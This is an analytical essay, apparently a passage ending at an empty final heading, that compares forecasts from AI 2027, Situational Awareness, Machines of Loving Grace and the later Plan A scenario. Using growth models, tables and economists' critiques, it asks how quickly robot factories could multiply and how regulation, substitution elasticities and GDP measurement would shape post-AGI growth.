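If *AI 2027* had no zones but was otherwise unchanged, OpenBrain would probably still reach 100,000 robots a month, perhaps somewhat later, because it makes them in car plants that already have permits, roads and electricity. It might even reach a million a month if nearly all American car plants converted. Ordinary safety and labour rules would slow the work, but governments wouldn't have to approve many new sites.

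The effect on later growth would be much larger. If a factory could build a copy of itself in one year, but each copy first needed three years of approvals, capacity would double every four years, or grow 19% a year. After ten years, capacity would be less than six times its starting level, instead of about 1,000 times without the approvals.

A superintelligence would try to avoid repeated waits for approval by applying for sites years before it needed them. But each doubling of capacity requires as much new capacity as already exists, so officials would have to approve twice as many sites as the time before. AI could write perfect applications and answer every objection within minutes, but people would still have to keep agreeing to new factories as they came closer to their homes.

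But regulation would hold back growth worldwide only if every country with enough land, energy and industry kept its rules. If one of them opened zones with looser rules, it could grow much faster than the others. The others could slow it down if it depended on them for chips or machine tools, but they would lose a lot of trade by doing so.

Growth depends more on the robots than on the zones. If AI directed human workers in the zones instead, output could still rise about tenfold, according to *The industrial explosion*, but that is only 3.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, growth would slow sharply in the fourth year because there would be no more workers to direct.

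The assumption about capable robots therefore matters most. Without them, factories can't keep multiplying, whatever the rules. If robots are good enough but governments keep their existing rules, factories multiply more slowly. Central planning matters least. The share of output that owners reinvest matters a great deal, but only once there are robots to do the extra work.

I think this ranking is fairly secure, mostly because the number of people can't double every year. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. Nobody knows how long approvals would take in a country that wanted robot factories but hadn't waived its rules, and the three-year figure here is only an illustration.

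The assumptions also depend on each other. Much smarter AI would probably design good robots sooner, and it might be better at persuading governments to open zones. In *AI 2027* it does both. The first exchange left out this dependence by assuming Amodei's AI already had the robot designs. If powerful AI needed ten years to develop those robots and superintelligence needed only one, then how far AI improves would matter most after all. Aschenbrenner expects the remaining work on robots to be mostly algorithmic, and extra intelligence should help a lot with that. It would help less if the hard part turns out to be hardware that wears out or is slow to test.

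### Purpose and background

The authors also had different reasons for writing, and some of these affected what they chose to depict. Amodei, for example, says he has professional experience in biology and neuroscience, two of the fields he covers. He wanted to avoid a science-fiction tone, with its uploaded minds and space exploration, because he thinks it makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated ideas about which futures are desirable. He also worries that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits.

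Amodei adds that his objection to the tone isn't about whether the technologies are possible or likely. So he may have left robot-covered deserts out of his essay even if he considered them quite likely.

Dario Amodei's background in biology research may explain the limits he lists in Machines of Loving Grace, though this is an inference. He mentions cell cultures that take days or weeks, and protein data he collected himself that was noisy and didn't show which cells the proteins came from. Someone with that experience might well notice delays and missing data more than an engineer would. But his background doesn't only make him cautious, since he also uses it to argue against biologists who think AI can do little more than analyse their data.

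Aschenbrenner was writing about national strategy. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with American companies preparing to invest trillions of dollars in a mobilization of "American industrial might". Its chapter titles include "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Free World Must Prevail" (Rose-Hulman, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1*, 2024).

Amodei and Aschenbrenner also have nearly opposite attitudes to sounding strange. Amodei worries that people will dismiss forecasts that sound like science fiction, while Aschenbrenner worries that sensible people will keep quiet for fear of sounding foolish. Situational Awareness gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and couldn't convince anyone that it mattered. Even after other scientists discovered fission, Enrico Fermi, Niels Bohr and most of their colleagues thought the "conservative"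 thing was to play down the danger. Both concerns are reasonable, but they are about how to persuade people and aren't evidence of how fast factories can be built.

Aschenbrenner says he used to do economics research and spent a lot of time on models of technological progress. This may be why he is comfortable arguing from automated labour to explosive growth in a few paragraphs. His strategic argument also doesn't depend on when factories are built, because he thinks even an early superintelligence might defeat a rival by hacking its military, before there were many robots. He calls the course of the 2030s "a story for another time".

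The *AI 2027* team tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They call the task impossible, like predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, but think the attempt is useful because it raises questions that a vaguer forecast would not.

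This helps explain why AI 2027's column in the table has so few gaps. Amodei also says that concrete details advance a discussion more than hedged abstractions do, but an essay can leave out a whole industry. A story that runs from 2027 to 2030 has to include something about factories in 2028, with or without good evidence. Writing one period at a time also means that mistakes can carry over. If AI improves too quickly in the scenario's 2027, the zones open too early in its 2028, and every later date is too early as well.

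The AI 2027 team's short biographies mention forecasting, AI safety, policy and computer science, but not manufacturing, and neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner claims experience in it. Engineers who have built car plants or opened mines could probably improve all three forecasts of production, at least for the early stages, when most of the machines and workers would still be familiar.

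## The dispute over physical bottlenecks, 2025–2026

None of the three texts contains a model of the whole economy. Economists have built several, and since 2025 they have been arguing with AI researchers about how much plentiful intelligence can make up for a shortage of physical work.

They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input to production can replace another. When it is above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below one, the scarcer input limits output.

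### A model with two inputs

Suppose production needs cognitive work (C), such as design and management, and physical work (P), such as digging, welding and carrying. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two start out equally important, output is

Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/P)

When C and P are both 1, output is also 1. If AI then increases cognitive work tenfold, output rises 82%, to 1.82. A hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98, and no amount of cognitive work can raise it above 2 while P stays at 1.

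Robots change this by making physical work grow. In the table, cognitive work grows tenfold every year. The last two columns show output if physical work grows 2% a year and if robots double it every year.

| Year | Cognitive work | Output, physical work growing 2% a year | Output, physical work doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.85 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.06 | 7.7 |
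| 3 | 1,000 | 2.12 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.16 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2.21 | 64.0 |

Without robots, output grows by 85% in the first year, 11% in the second and about 2% in the fourth. With robots, output soon settles into doubling every year, because physical work doubles at that rate.

A lower elasticity would make the early gain smaller but wouldn't change the long-run growth rate. If both inputs double, output doubles, however poorly one substitutes for the other. So a low elasticity is a good reason to expect only a limited gain from AI that can't do physical work, but not to expect slow growth once robots can do all of it.

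The model is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats the two inputs as separate, but AI could raise P without robots by directing human workers.

### Weak links

A weak link is a task that holds back everything depending on it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

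The historical record also supports his view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, stresses that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate.

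The best reply is that none of those inventions could supply its own workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects robots to remove that limit. His reply is convincing only for robots that can do nearly everything, so the history doesn't settle the question.

Jones has also tried to put numbers on weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, consider what would happen if AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while the amount of all other work stayed the same. If people currently spend a share s of GDP on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

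(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to three cases. Jones and Tonetti take software to be 2% of GDP and suppose cognitive labour accounts for a third.

| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half the economy, as in the two-input model | 50% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

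The elasticity matters enormously, but economists have only rough estimates of it. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and mention a 2025 study by Young that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at around 0.4 to 0.5. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 between tasks, which goes back to a 2019 estimate from three broad groups of occupations, but they say estimates range from below one to above one. All these estimates are based on how firms responded to earlier machines, which could do far less than the AI in question.

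Korinek and colleagues also estimate what AI could do by 2030 without any rapid advance in robots. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15% a year. In the two-input model, such growth could not last long unless physical work sped up too. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave robots out.

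The formula also overstates how much weak links limit output, because it assumes that the amount of other work stays the same. If AI took over all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could look for physical work. In the two-input model, if half the workforce moved, physical work would double, and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. Binder similarly argues that if machines can do all but one task in twenty, people can all move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more people.

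But workers would have to be good at their new jobs. Korinek and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who struggles to become an electrician. AI guidance of the kind *AI 2027* describes might help, but workers would still need time to develop manual skills.

### When machines take over more tasks each year

Weak links can change. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines take over a growing share of tasks while people do the rest. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025), explains the model.

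In the model, tasks substitute poorly for each other and machinery is plentiful. As machines take over more tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, halving the share of tasks that need people quadruples output. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, output therefore grows by about 2% a year. More than a century of automation is thus compatible with steady growth, as long as some tasks remain for people. If machines take over the last of them, labour no longer limits growth.

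Jones and Tonetti think automation explains most past growth. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT's research tool when machines took over each task, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Some of their results become much weaker when they assume that automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported.

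They then simulate the future under two assumptions. In one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in American business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than workers, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That can't literally happen, but it means growth would become extremely fast.

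Several assumptions hold growth down in these simulations. New ideas raise machine productivity by the same proportion on every task, and workers improve by only 0.5% a year at tasks they do themselves. People also always invest 20% of GDP in new capital, rather than consuming less and investing more when robots could build more robots.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to the treatment of ideas, because inventors have the most to gain from working on whichever tasks hold everything else back. Trammell and Korinek describe a related effect in which wages rise as machines become plentiful, until even expensive robots are worth building. Coey also suggests counting AI systems as an additional workforce that can grow much faster than the human one.

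These are good objections, though Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model with them. More profit also doesn't guarantee a quick solution. For example, people have long wanted cheaper care for the elderly.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones will consider. They disagree mostly about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, which past data can't settle. Computers improved quickly by historical standards, but human researchers were in charge. If superintelligence did the research, progress might be even faster.

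### Automating research and automating production

Trammell and Korinek's most useful result for the three forecasts is that automating production and automating research have very different effects.

If machines can do all production, including making more machines, the stock of machines grows at a rate of

s × A − d

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that owners reinvest, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. If each machine can build one machine a year, owners reinvest 60%, and 10% of machines wear out, the stock grows by 50% a year without any new inventions. If engineers also keep raising A, growth accelerates.

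This result assumes that machines can replace workers well throughout production, that owners keep saving, and that no scarce resource becomes a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek also consider a case in which robots can build robots but people still have to help make what households buy. Robots might then multiply very quickly while consumption grew slowly. So *AI 2027* could be right about factories even if ordinary people noticed much less change than it describes.

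Scarce land or minerals slow growth less than one might expect, because natural resources account for under 5% of income. If their share stays at 5% as the economy grows, which implies an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else, and technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by about 1.5% a year without full automation and 20% with it. If resources are harder to replace than this, output eventually can't grow faster than the efficiency with which people use them.

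Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. That leaves room for only about twelve doublings of energy use. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in about twelve years unless it used less energy per unit of output or got energy from elsewhere.

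Automating only research has a much smaller effect in Trammell and Korinek's standard case. They use an estimate that doubling productivity takes about eight times as much research effort. If production still needs people and the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises long-run technological progress from about 0.33% a year to 0.5%. A burst of faster progress could come first. They estimate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

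Research could still lead to an explosion if doubling the effort more than doubled technology, because the extra output would fund even more research. Semiconductors may meet this condition, since each doubling of effort has produced roughly five doublings of efficiency, and software seems to meet it too. But progress might depend on experiments that must be done in sequence, which is close to Amodei's point about unavoidable delays. It might also require information that people get only by making and using things, in which case a country of geniuses in a datacenter would still have to wait for that information from factories.

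Korinek and colleagues estimate that automated research would raise output per worker by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research still requires physical work. They consider this a low estimate because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Even so, it is far from the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which research makes AI superhuman within months.

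Trammell and Korinek think automated research still matters, because it could bring robots that automate production much sooner. Aschenbrenner expects this sequence. In Trammell and Korinek's models, though, sustained growth comes from the robots, and discoveries that are never used in production contribute little to it.

### The case for an industrial explosion

*The industrial explosion*, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest argument that robots could multiply this quickly. It describes three stages. AI first directs human labour, then robot factories copy themselves about once a year, and finally atomically precise manufacturing lets machines build things by positioning individual atoms.

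Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the same stages in an interview for Forethought, where they also consider a case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits set by natural resources. At one doubling a week, growth would reach the limit of available sunlight in about three months, so even if possible, it couldn't last long on Earth without using far less energy.

They think the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason, suggested by Trammell and Korinek's results, is that software researchers have to keep finding ideas, which may get harder, whereas a robot factory can grow just by building another factory like itself.

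Binder has since estimated the yearly doubling from much better data than the car-factory comparison in *AI 2027*. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the machines and buildings each industry owns. In his model, he replaced the workers with robots and chips, then calculated the whole system's maximum growth rate.

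He finds that it could double roughly every year. Allowing for construction time, it would still double in well under two years. If owners reinvested only half the output, doubling would take 20 months. The robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the result. By comparison, Denain and Rivière find that robot production has lately doubled about every three years on average, though robots do not yet build themselves.

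This is the best evidence so far for the yearly doubling in *AI 2027*, because it covers the supply chain and requires neither superintelligence nor new technology. But it assumes that AI can operate machines well enough to replace every worker. Binder thinks AI that could do all remote work would already have the necessary skills, and notes that people have done surgery and handled radioactive material by remote control for decades. These examples show that the hardware can do skilled work, but not that it can do so cheaply and all day on a muddy building site.

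Input-output tables also fix the proportions in which each industry buys its inputs. Real factories could adopt methods designed for robots, which would speed up growth, but they could also run into shortages that the American economy did not face in 2017. Binder expects cheap oil to run short after the economy has grown severalfold. He thinks the doubling time would be closer to two years if people chose solar, batteries and nuclear power over coal and gas. He is less worried about other minerals, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much.

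The yearly doubling also takes time to begin, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly. Binder estimates that after AGI arrives, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, and total production would take several years to double.

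Binder's schedule is much closer to Aschenbrenner's timing than to the race ending of *AI 2027*, where robots cover large parts of the ocean about two years after the first zones open. On Binder's schedule, the world would not yet have doubled its electricity supply by then. He assumes that technology stays the same, so superintelligence might well do better. But the later dates in *AI 2027* would then require new methods of generating power and building factories almost immediately.

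In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder says that doubling would remain roughly annual even under heavy regulation. He presumably means rules about how to build, since a ban on building a factory would prevent any growth there. He answers the possibility of bans much as Scott Alexander does, arguing that competition would eventually lead some country to accept the robots. This makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but gives little indication of how long the first country would take to agree.

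### Slow diffusion and normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing an AI method, making useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps. They expect the economic effects to take decades because adoption depends on how quickly people, companies and institutions can change. Their main comparison is with electricity. Factory owners got the full benefit of electric motors only after redesigning their buildings and changing how people worked in them.

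Jones also thinks history suggests the change will be slow, since electricity and computers each took about 50 years to transform the economy. But he thinks AI will eventually change the world much more than the internet did.

Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars or trains, because an employer can hire an experienced welder without redesigning the factory. He adds that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. His reply is a good one for office work, where a company can give a new AI worker an account within minutes. But a robot welder has to be shipped, and the factory may need a new layout, a larger power connection and somebody who can repair the robot.

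He also says that a few years of diffusion hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is when the explosion will happen. But the three forecasts differ over the interval between superintelligence and the factories, and a few years matter a great deal there. A three-year delay would quadruple the time *AI 2027* allows for production to reach a million robots a month.

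Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team on more than the titles of their work suggest. In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be one if it were built and deployed in the near future.

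So evidence that companies adopt today's AI slowly is not really evidence against robot factories after superintelligence. Both groups expect slow adoption before then, although *AI 2027* expects that period to end much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI would not be normal, but that doesn't commit them to predicting a million robots a month or any other rate of production.

### Why GDP might miss a robot boom

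Even if the factories did multiply, GDP might not clearly reflect it. When an industry makes far more of something, the price usually falls. If the price falls faster than output rises, people spend less on it in total, and it counts for less in GDP growth. Computers, for example, became vastly more powerful and widespread, but Jones shows that information technology still accounts for only a few percent of the value American industry adds.

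Suppose robots make goods that account for 20% of spending, and people provide services that account for the other 80%. Output of the goods doubles every year, output of the services stays constant, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Each doubling then cuts the relative price of the goods by three quarters. The table compares two ways of adding up the result.

| Year | Goods made by robots | Their share of spending | Real GDP, updating prices as they change | Real GDP at the original prices |
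|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 11% | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 3% | 1.21 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.8% | 1.24 | 7.2 |

After five years the robots are making 32 times as many goods, but GDP has grown by either 24% or 620%, depending on which prices statisticians use to measure it. American statisticians update those prices every year, so they would report a figure close to 24%. Reported growth would be high in the first year and fall below 1% by the fifth, even though factory output kept doubling.

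The lower figure is reasonable as a measure of living standards, because a household with 32 times as many appliances, but no more teaching, nursing or child care, may be only a little better off. But the figure is a poor guide to how many drones a country could build, so Binder measures physical output instead of GDP.

However, prices might not fall so quickly. Binder expects them to rise at the start of the boom, as investors compete for machinery and building workers. He also estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so people could absorb a lot of extra goods before losing interest. Spending on robots can also remain high as long as owners keep buying them to make more robots. Much of the boom would then show up in GDP, at least in its early years.

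Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30% annual growth is therefore riskier than his forecast of robot factories, because it requires both that the factories multiply and that people keep spending a large share of their money on what the factories make. *AI 2027* forecasts a number of machines, a million robots a month, so its forecast could come true in a year when GDP grew by 10%.

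## What the authors forecast in 2026

The *AI 2027* team now expects superintelligence a few years later than in its first scenario, but its forecasts of factory growth are no more cautious. In July 2026 it published a second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called *Plan A*. In *Plan A*, the American economy nearly doubles every year through most of the 2030s, even though AI doesn't surpass the best human experts in that decade.

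The team calls *Plan A* a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander calls it "a wish list" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The team sees only a 5–20% chance that governments will do anything like this, according to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

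The growth figures are still a conditional forecast, from the team's economic model, of what would happen if governments adopted the plan. Even someone who thinks the treaty is hopeless can learn from them how fast the team thinks robots could multiply.

### The economy doubles, not its growth rate

The introduction to the Kokotajlo interview describes "economic growth roughly doubling every year", which could mean that the economy doubles each year or that its growth rate does. If the growth rate doubles, growth of 85% in 2033 becomes 170% in 2034 and more than 5,000% in 2039, and the economy becomes about four million times as large over those seven years.

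Kokotajlo is referring to the economy. He told Rodriguez that countries would limit growth "to about one doubling a year", and the other figures are consistent with this reading.

| Period | What happens in *Plan A* |
|---|---|
| 2027–28 | AI is more capable than in 2026, but people still have to manage it, even when it writes code |
| 2032 | real GDP grows by about 50% |
| 2033–39 | American output grows by a little over 80% a year |
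| mid-2030s | AI reaches the level of top human experts, and governments halt further improvement |
| 2036–37 | 8% of Americans have jobs |
| The 2030s as a whole | world GDP becomes about 200 times as large |
| 2040 | superintelligence |

The figure of 200 comes from a footnote that originally read "200x orders of magnitude", as a reader of AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out. "Orders of magnitude" is clearly a mistake, because the same footnote has the average person's real wealth rising about 200-fold. A 200-fold increase in ten years is 7.6 doublings, or average growth of 70% a year. If the world grew at the American rate from 2033 to 2039, output would rise about 61-fold in those seven years. To reach 200-fold over the decade, output would also have to more than triple between the start of 2030 and the end of 2032. That requires growth of around 50% a year, several years before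 AI matches top experts.

Kokotajlo expects people's material needs to be more than met. He expects robots to build new apartment blocks, goods to become very cheap, and the government to pay everyone a "citizens' dividend". Nearly half of the US population, which includes children and pensioners, has a job today. If that share fell to 8%, about five in six of those workers would no longer have paid work.

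### Growth without superintelligence

Kokotajlo's argument for such fast growth is that AI as good as top experts is in effect an extra population. It doubles once or twice a year because that is how fast factories can make chips and robots. At first this population can do only desk jobs, but robots later let it do physical ones. While it is small, it has little effect on the whole economy, but once it outnumbers people, the economy grows nearly as fast as the AI population.

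To see how sudden this can be, suppose artificial workers start at 1% of the human workforce, each does as much as one person, and output is proportional to the total number of workers.

| Year | Artificial workers per human worker, doubling once a year | Growth of the economy that year | Artificial workers per human worker, doubling twice a year | Growth of the economy that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
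| 2 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.16 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 7% | 2.6 | 117% |
| 6 | 0.64 | 24% | 41 | 273% |
| 8 | 2.6 | 56% | 655 | 298% |
| 10 | 10 | 84% | 10,486 | 300% |

With one doubling a year, growth stays in single digits for four years and reaches *Plan A*'s rate in the tenth year. With two doublings a year, it passes that rate in the fourth year. GDP statistics could therefore look fairly normal until shortly before the boom.

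However, the calculation treats all workers as interchangeable. In the economists' models in the previous section, a huge supply of desk workers adds little if nobody can do the physical work. Growth like this therefore depends mostly on the number of capable robots, and AI systems in data centres could multiply for years without producing it.

Kokotajlo seems to agree that the kind of AI matters a lot. He guesses that if all AI progress stopped today, existing systems would still bring a transformation comparable to the internet, spread over 20 years. He thinks people find 50% annual growth fantastical because they imagine only more copies of today's AI with better software around them. The internet left America's long-run growth rate at about 2%, so by his comparison, almost all the extraordinary growth in *Plan A* has to come from abilities that AI doesn't yet have.

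### Robots by permit

*Plan A* keeps the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, but governments monitor the factories inside them much as they monitor data centres. A review on LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes the main limits. The participating countries let production of robots and computing grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032, the United States is capped at 80 million robots and chips equivalent to five billion H100s. Companies want so many more robots that a permit for one costs around $200,000.

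That price is the best evidence that the limit on growth in *Plan A* is political. A company would pay $200,000 for permission to use a robot only if it expected the robot to earn back that sum plus its own cost. So in the scenario, factories could make more robots than governments allow. Kokotajlo explains that countries restrict growth because they worry that faster growth would be destabilizing. According to the footnote on world GDP, GDP would grow even more without the negotiated limits.

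The permits also pay for much of the dividend. If companies bought all 80 million robot permits in one year, the government would collect $16 trillion. The 2032 dividend of $45,000 per American comes to about $15 trillion. The government also sells computing permits, so it could afford the dividend even if the robot permits raised somewhat less.

*Plan A*'s limit of fourfold growth a year is fairly loose by present standards. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, so the limit would let it grow faster than it does now. Robot production has lately doubled only about every three years, according to Denain and Rivière, so the limit would affect robots only if production sped up to doubling every six months.

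If the 80 million robots were all in use and each could do a person's job for 20 hours a day, they would supply as many working hours as 280 million full-time employees, about 1.7 times the American labour force. This fits Kokotajlo's argument, since growth in *Plan A* rises above 80% the following year.

Building that many by 2032 would be difficult. Denain and Rivière thought the world might make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. In *Plan A*, however, 2027 and 2028 are much like 2026, so the surge would probably start later. Many of the 80 million could be simpler machines, and AI might run the factories better than the human managers Denain and Rivière assumed, but the scenario seems to depend on both helping a good deal.

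Electricity for the chips may be a harder problem. At the one kilowatt per H100-equivalent that Aschenbrenner assumed, five billion would use 5,000 GW, ten times the average output of all American power plants. Newer chips do more with each watt, but even if efficiency improved by 35% a year from 2024 to 2032, the chips would need about 450 GW, nearly as much as the whole country now produces. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and in *Plan A* people still have to manage their AI systems in 2028. Companies might therefore run out of power before they ran out of computing permits. A power shortage wouldn't stop robots from multiplying, but physical limits could matter more in 2032 than they do in the scenario.

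The number of robots also grows much faster than the economy. If the number of American robots grew fourfold every year after 2032, there would be 20 billion by 2036, or about 60 per person. Output would rise only about tenfold over the same four years. This might be because governments tighten the cap to keep growth near one doubling a year, or because each extra robot adds much less than the last.

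The LessWrong reviewer largely endorses the plan but expects slower growth, of 30–60% a year. They also expect governments to adopt weaker restrictions than the team wants, which by itself should speed growth up. So the lower estimate must reflect more doubt about how fast the economy could grow even if governments allowed it.

The reviewer thinks the cap on robots will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on the number each country already had. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two. Failure to agree would remove one of the limits on growth, so it wouldn't bring back ordinary growth.

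In *Plan A*, governments might also have to destroy some of the new industry. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing it, and the scenario provides for bombing robots or having them self-destruct. This is meant to prevent a new race to superintelligence from starting with far more computing power than before. The cap on robots also helps, because a country with a huge robot workforce could quickly rebuild its chip plants.

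Someone from Lightcone, an organization whose staff helped make *Plan A*, preferred a different way to slow AI down. Commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement, they favoured heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power. Research on better algorithms would continue, but companies wouldn't build huge numbers of data centres. The commenter thought this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would probably also make the industrial boom smaller, since there would be fewer chips to run the artificial workforce.

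### What changed after AI 2027

The team's dates are now two or three years later. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in *Plan A* it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. If factories still needed a year after that, production would reach a million robots a month in about 2031 instead of late 2028. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably progress a bit faster than in *Plan A*. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and he expects superintelligence not long afterwards, so production might reach that rate around 2030.

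| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2040 |
| AI during the first robot boom | superintelligent | at or below the level of top experts |
| Robots | a million a month by the end of 2028 | up to 80 million in the United States in 2032 |
| Main limit on the number of robots | how fast factories can convert and expand | permits |
| Growth of the economy | roughly tripling every year within a few years | just over 80% a year in the United States |
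| People's work | almost everyone obsolete by the end of 2029 | 8% of Americans in jobs by 2036–37 |

Superintelligence arrives more than twelve years later in *Plan A*, but robots are delayed much less. If factories made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and then doubled production every year, they would have made 80 million by the middle of 2031. *Plan A* allows the United States alone 80 million in 2032.

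*Plan A* also reverses the order of events in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence comes first and designs the robots. In *Plan A*, robots do most of the physical work years before superintelligence exists. Many people could therefore lose their jobs to machines that are not superhuman, even under a policy meant to slow AI down.

*AI 2027* estimated that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences would double in about a year. Kokotajlo now expects chips and robots to double once or twice a year with AI no smarter than top experts. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because only the first is for an economy that has to build its own mines and power plants, but the team has not lowered its estimate of what factories could do. Growth is slower in *Plan A* than in the race ending because AI remains less capable and governments restrict production, both of which are political choices.

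### Robots that people can actually use

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objected to the economics of *Plan A* in a long critique. He doubts real GDP will grow by 50% in 2032. He thinks *Plan A* moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and well integrated into organizations, and then to robots that reproduce the whole industrial system.

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team replies that it has explained at length why it expects AI to spread fast and growth to explode, and that Krier doesn't engage with its reasons. In the comments, one member of the team argues that if AI can fully automate the supply chains for robots and chips, fast exponential growth follows from any reasonable model. He suspects that Krier doesn't believe AI will ever become that capable.

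A commenter objected that people in such disputes usually agree about AI's raw ability but disagree about what that ability would let it do. Buyers might also pay extra for things made by people, or compete for goods such as status that robots can't make more plentiful. These would be reasons to expect more than 8% of Americans to keep their jobs, or GDP to grow more slowly than factory output. The team member answered that he tends to find the opposite: people say they disagree about real-world bottlenecks when they really disagree about how capable AI will become.

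His argument about growth is strong assuming the supply chains are already automated, and Binder's calculation gives a similar doubling time. But Krier was largely asking how long automating them would take, which his argument doesn't cover. A robot might weld perfectly in tests and still need a safety certificate, an insurer, and a factory owner willing to stop production to install it.

The team member also defends his view by describing AI that thinks 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people and makes discoveries too complicated for them to understand. *Plan A* has no such AI before 2040, so its growth in the early 2030s has to come from systems below the level of top experts, working in zones where governments have simplified the rules. The zones would solve much of the legal problem that Krier raises, but engineers would still have to make the robots reliable and companies to reorganize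 around them.

In the interview, Kokotajlo accepts one limit of this kind. He says the social side of life will change much less than the speed of AI would suggest, because people will still think at their ordinary speed. With AI assistants thinking 100 times as fast, he expects the pace of social change to fall somewhere between the two speeds. He applies this to politics, religion and ideology, but not to factories. If companies and regulators also have to wait for people to decide, some of the same delay would apply to production.

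### How far apart the authors are now

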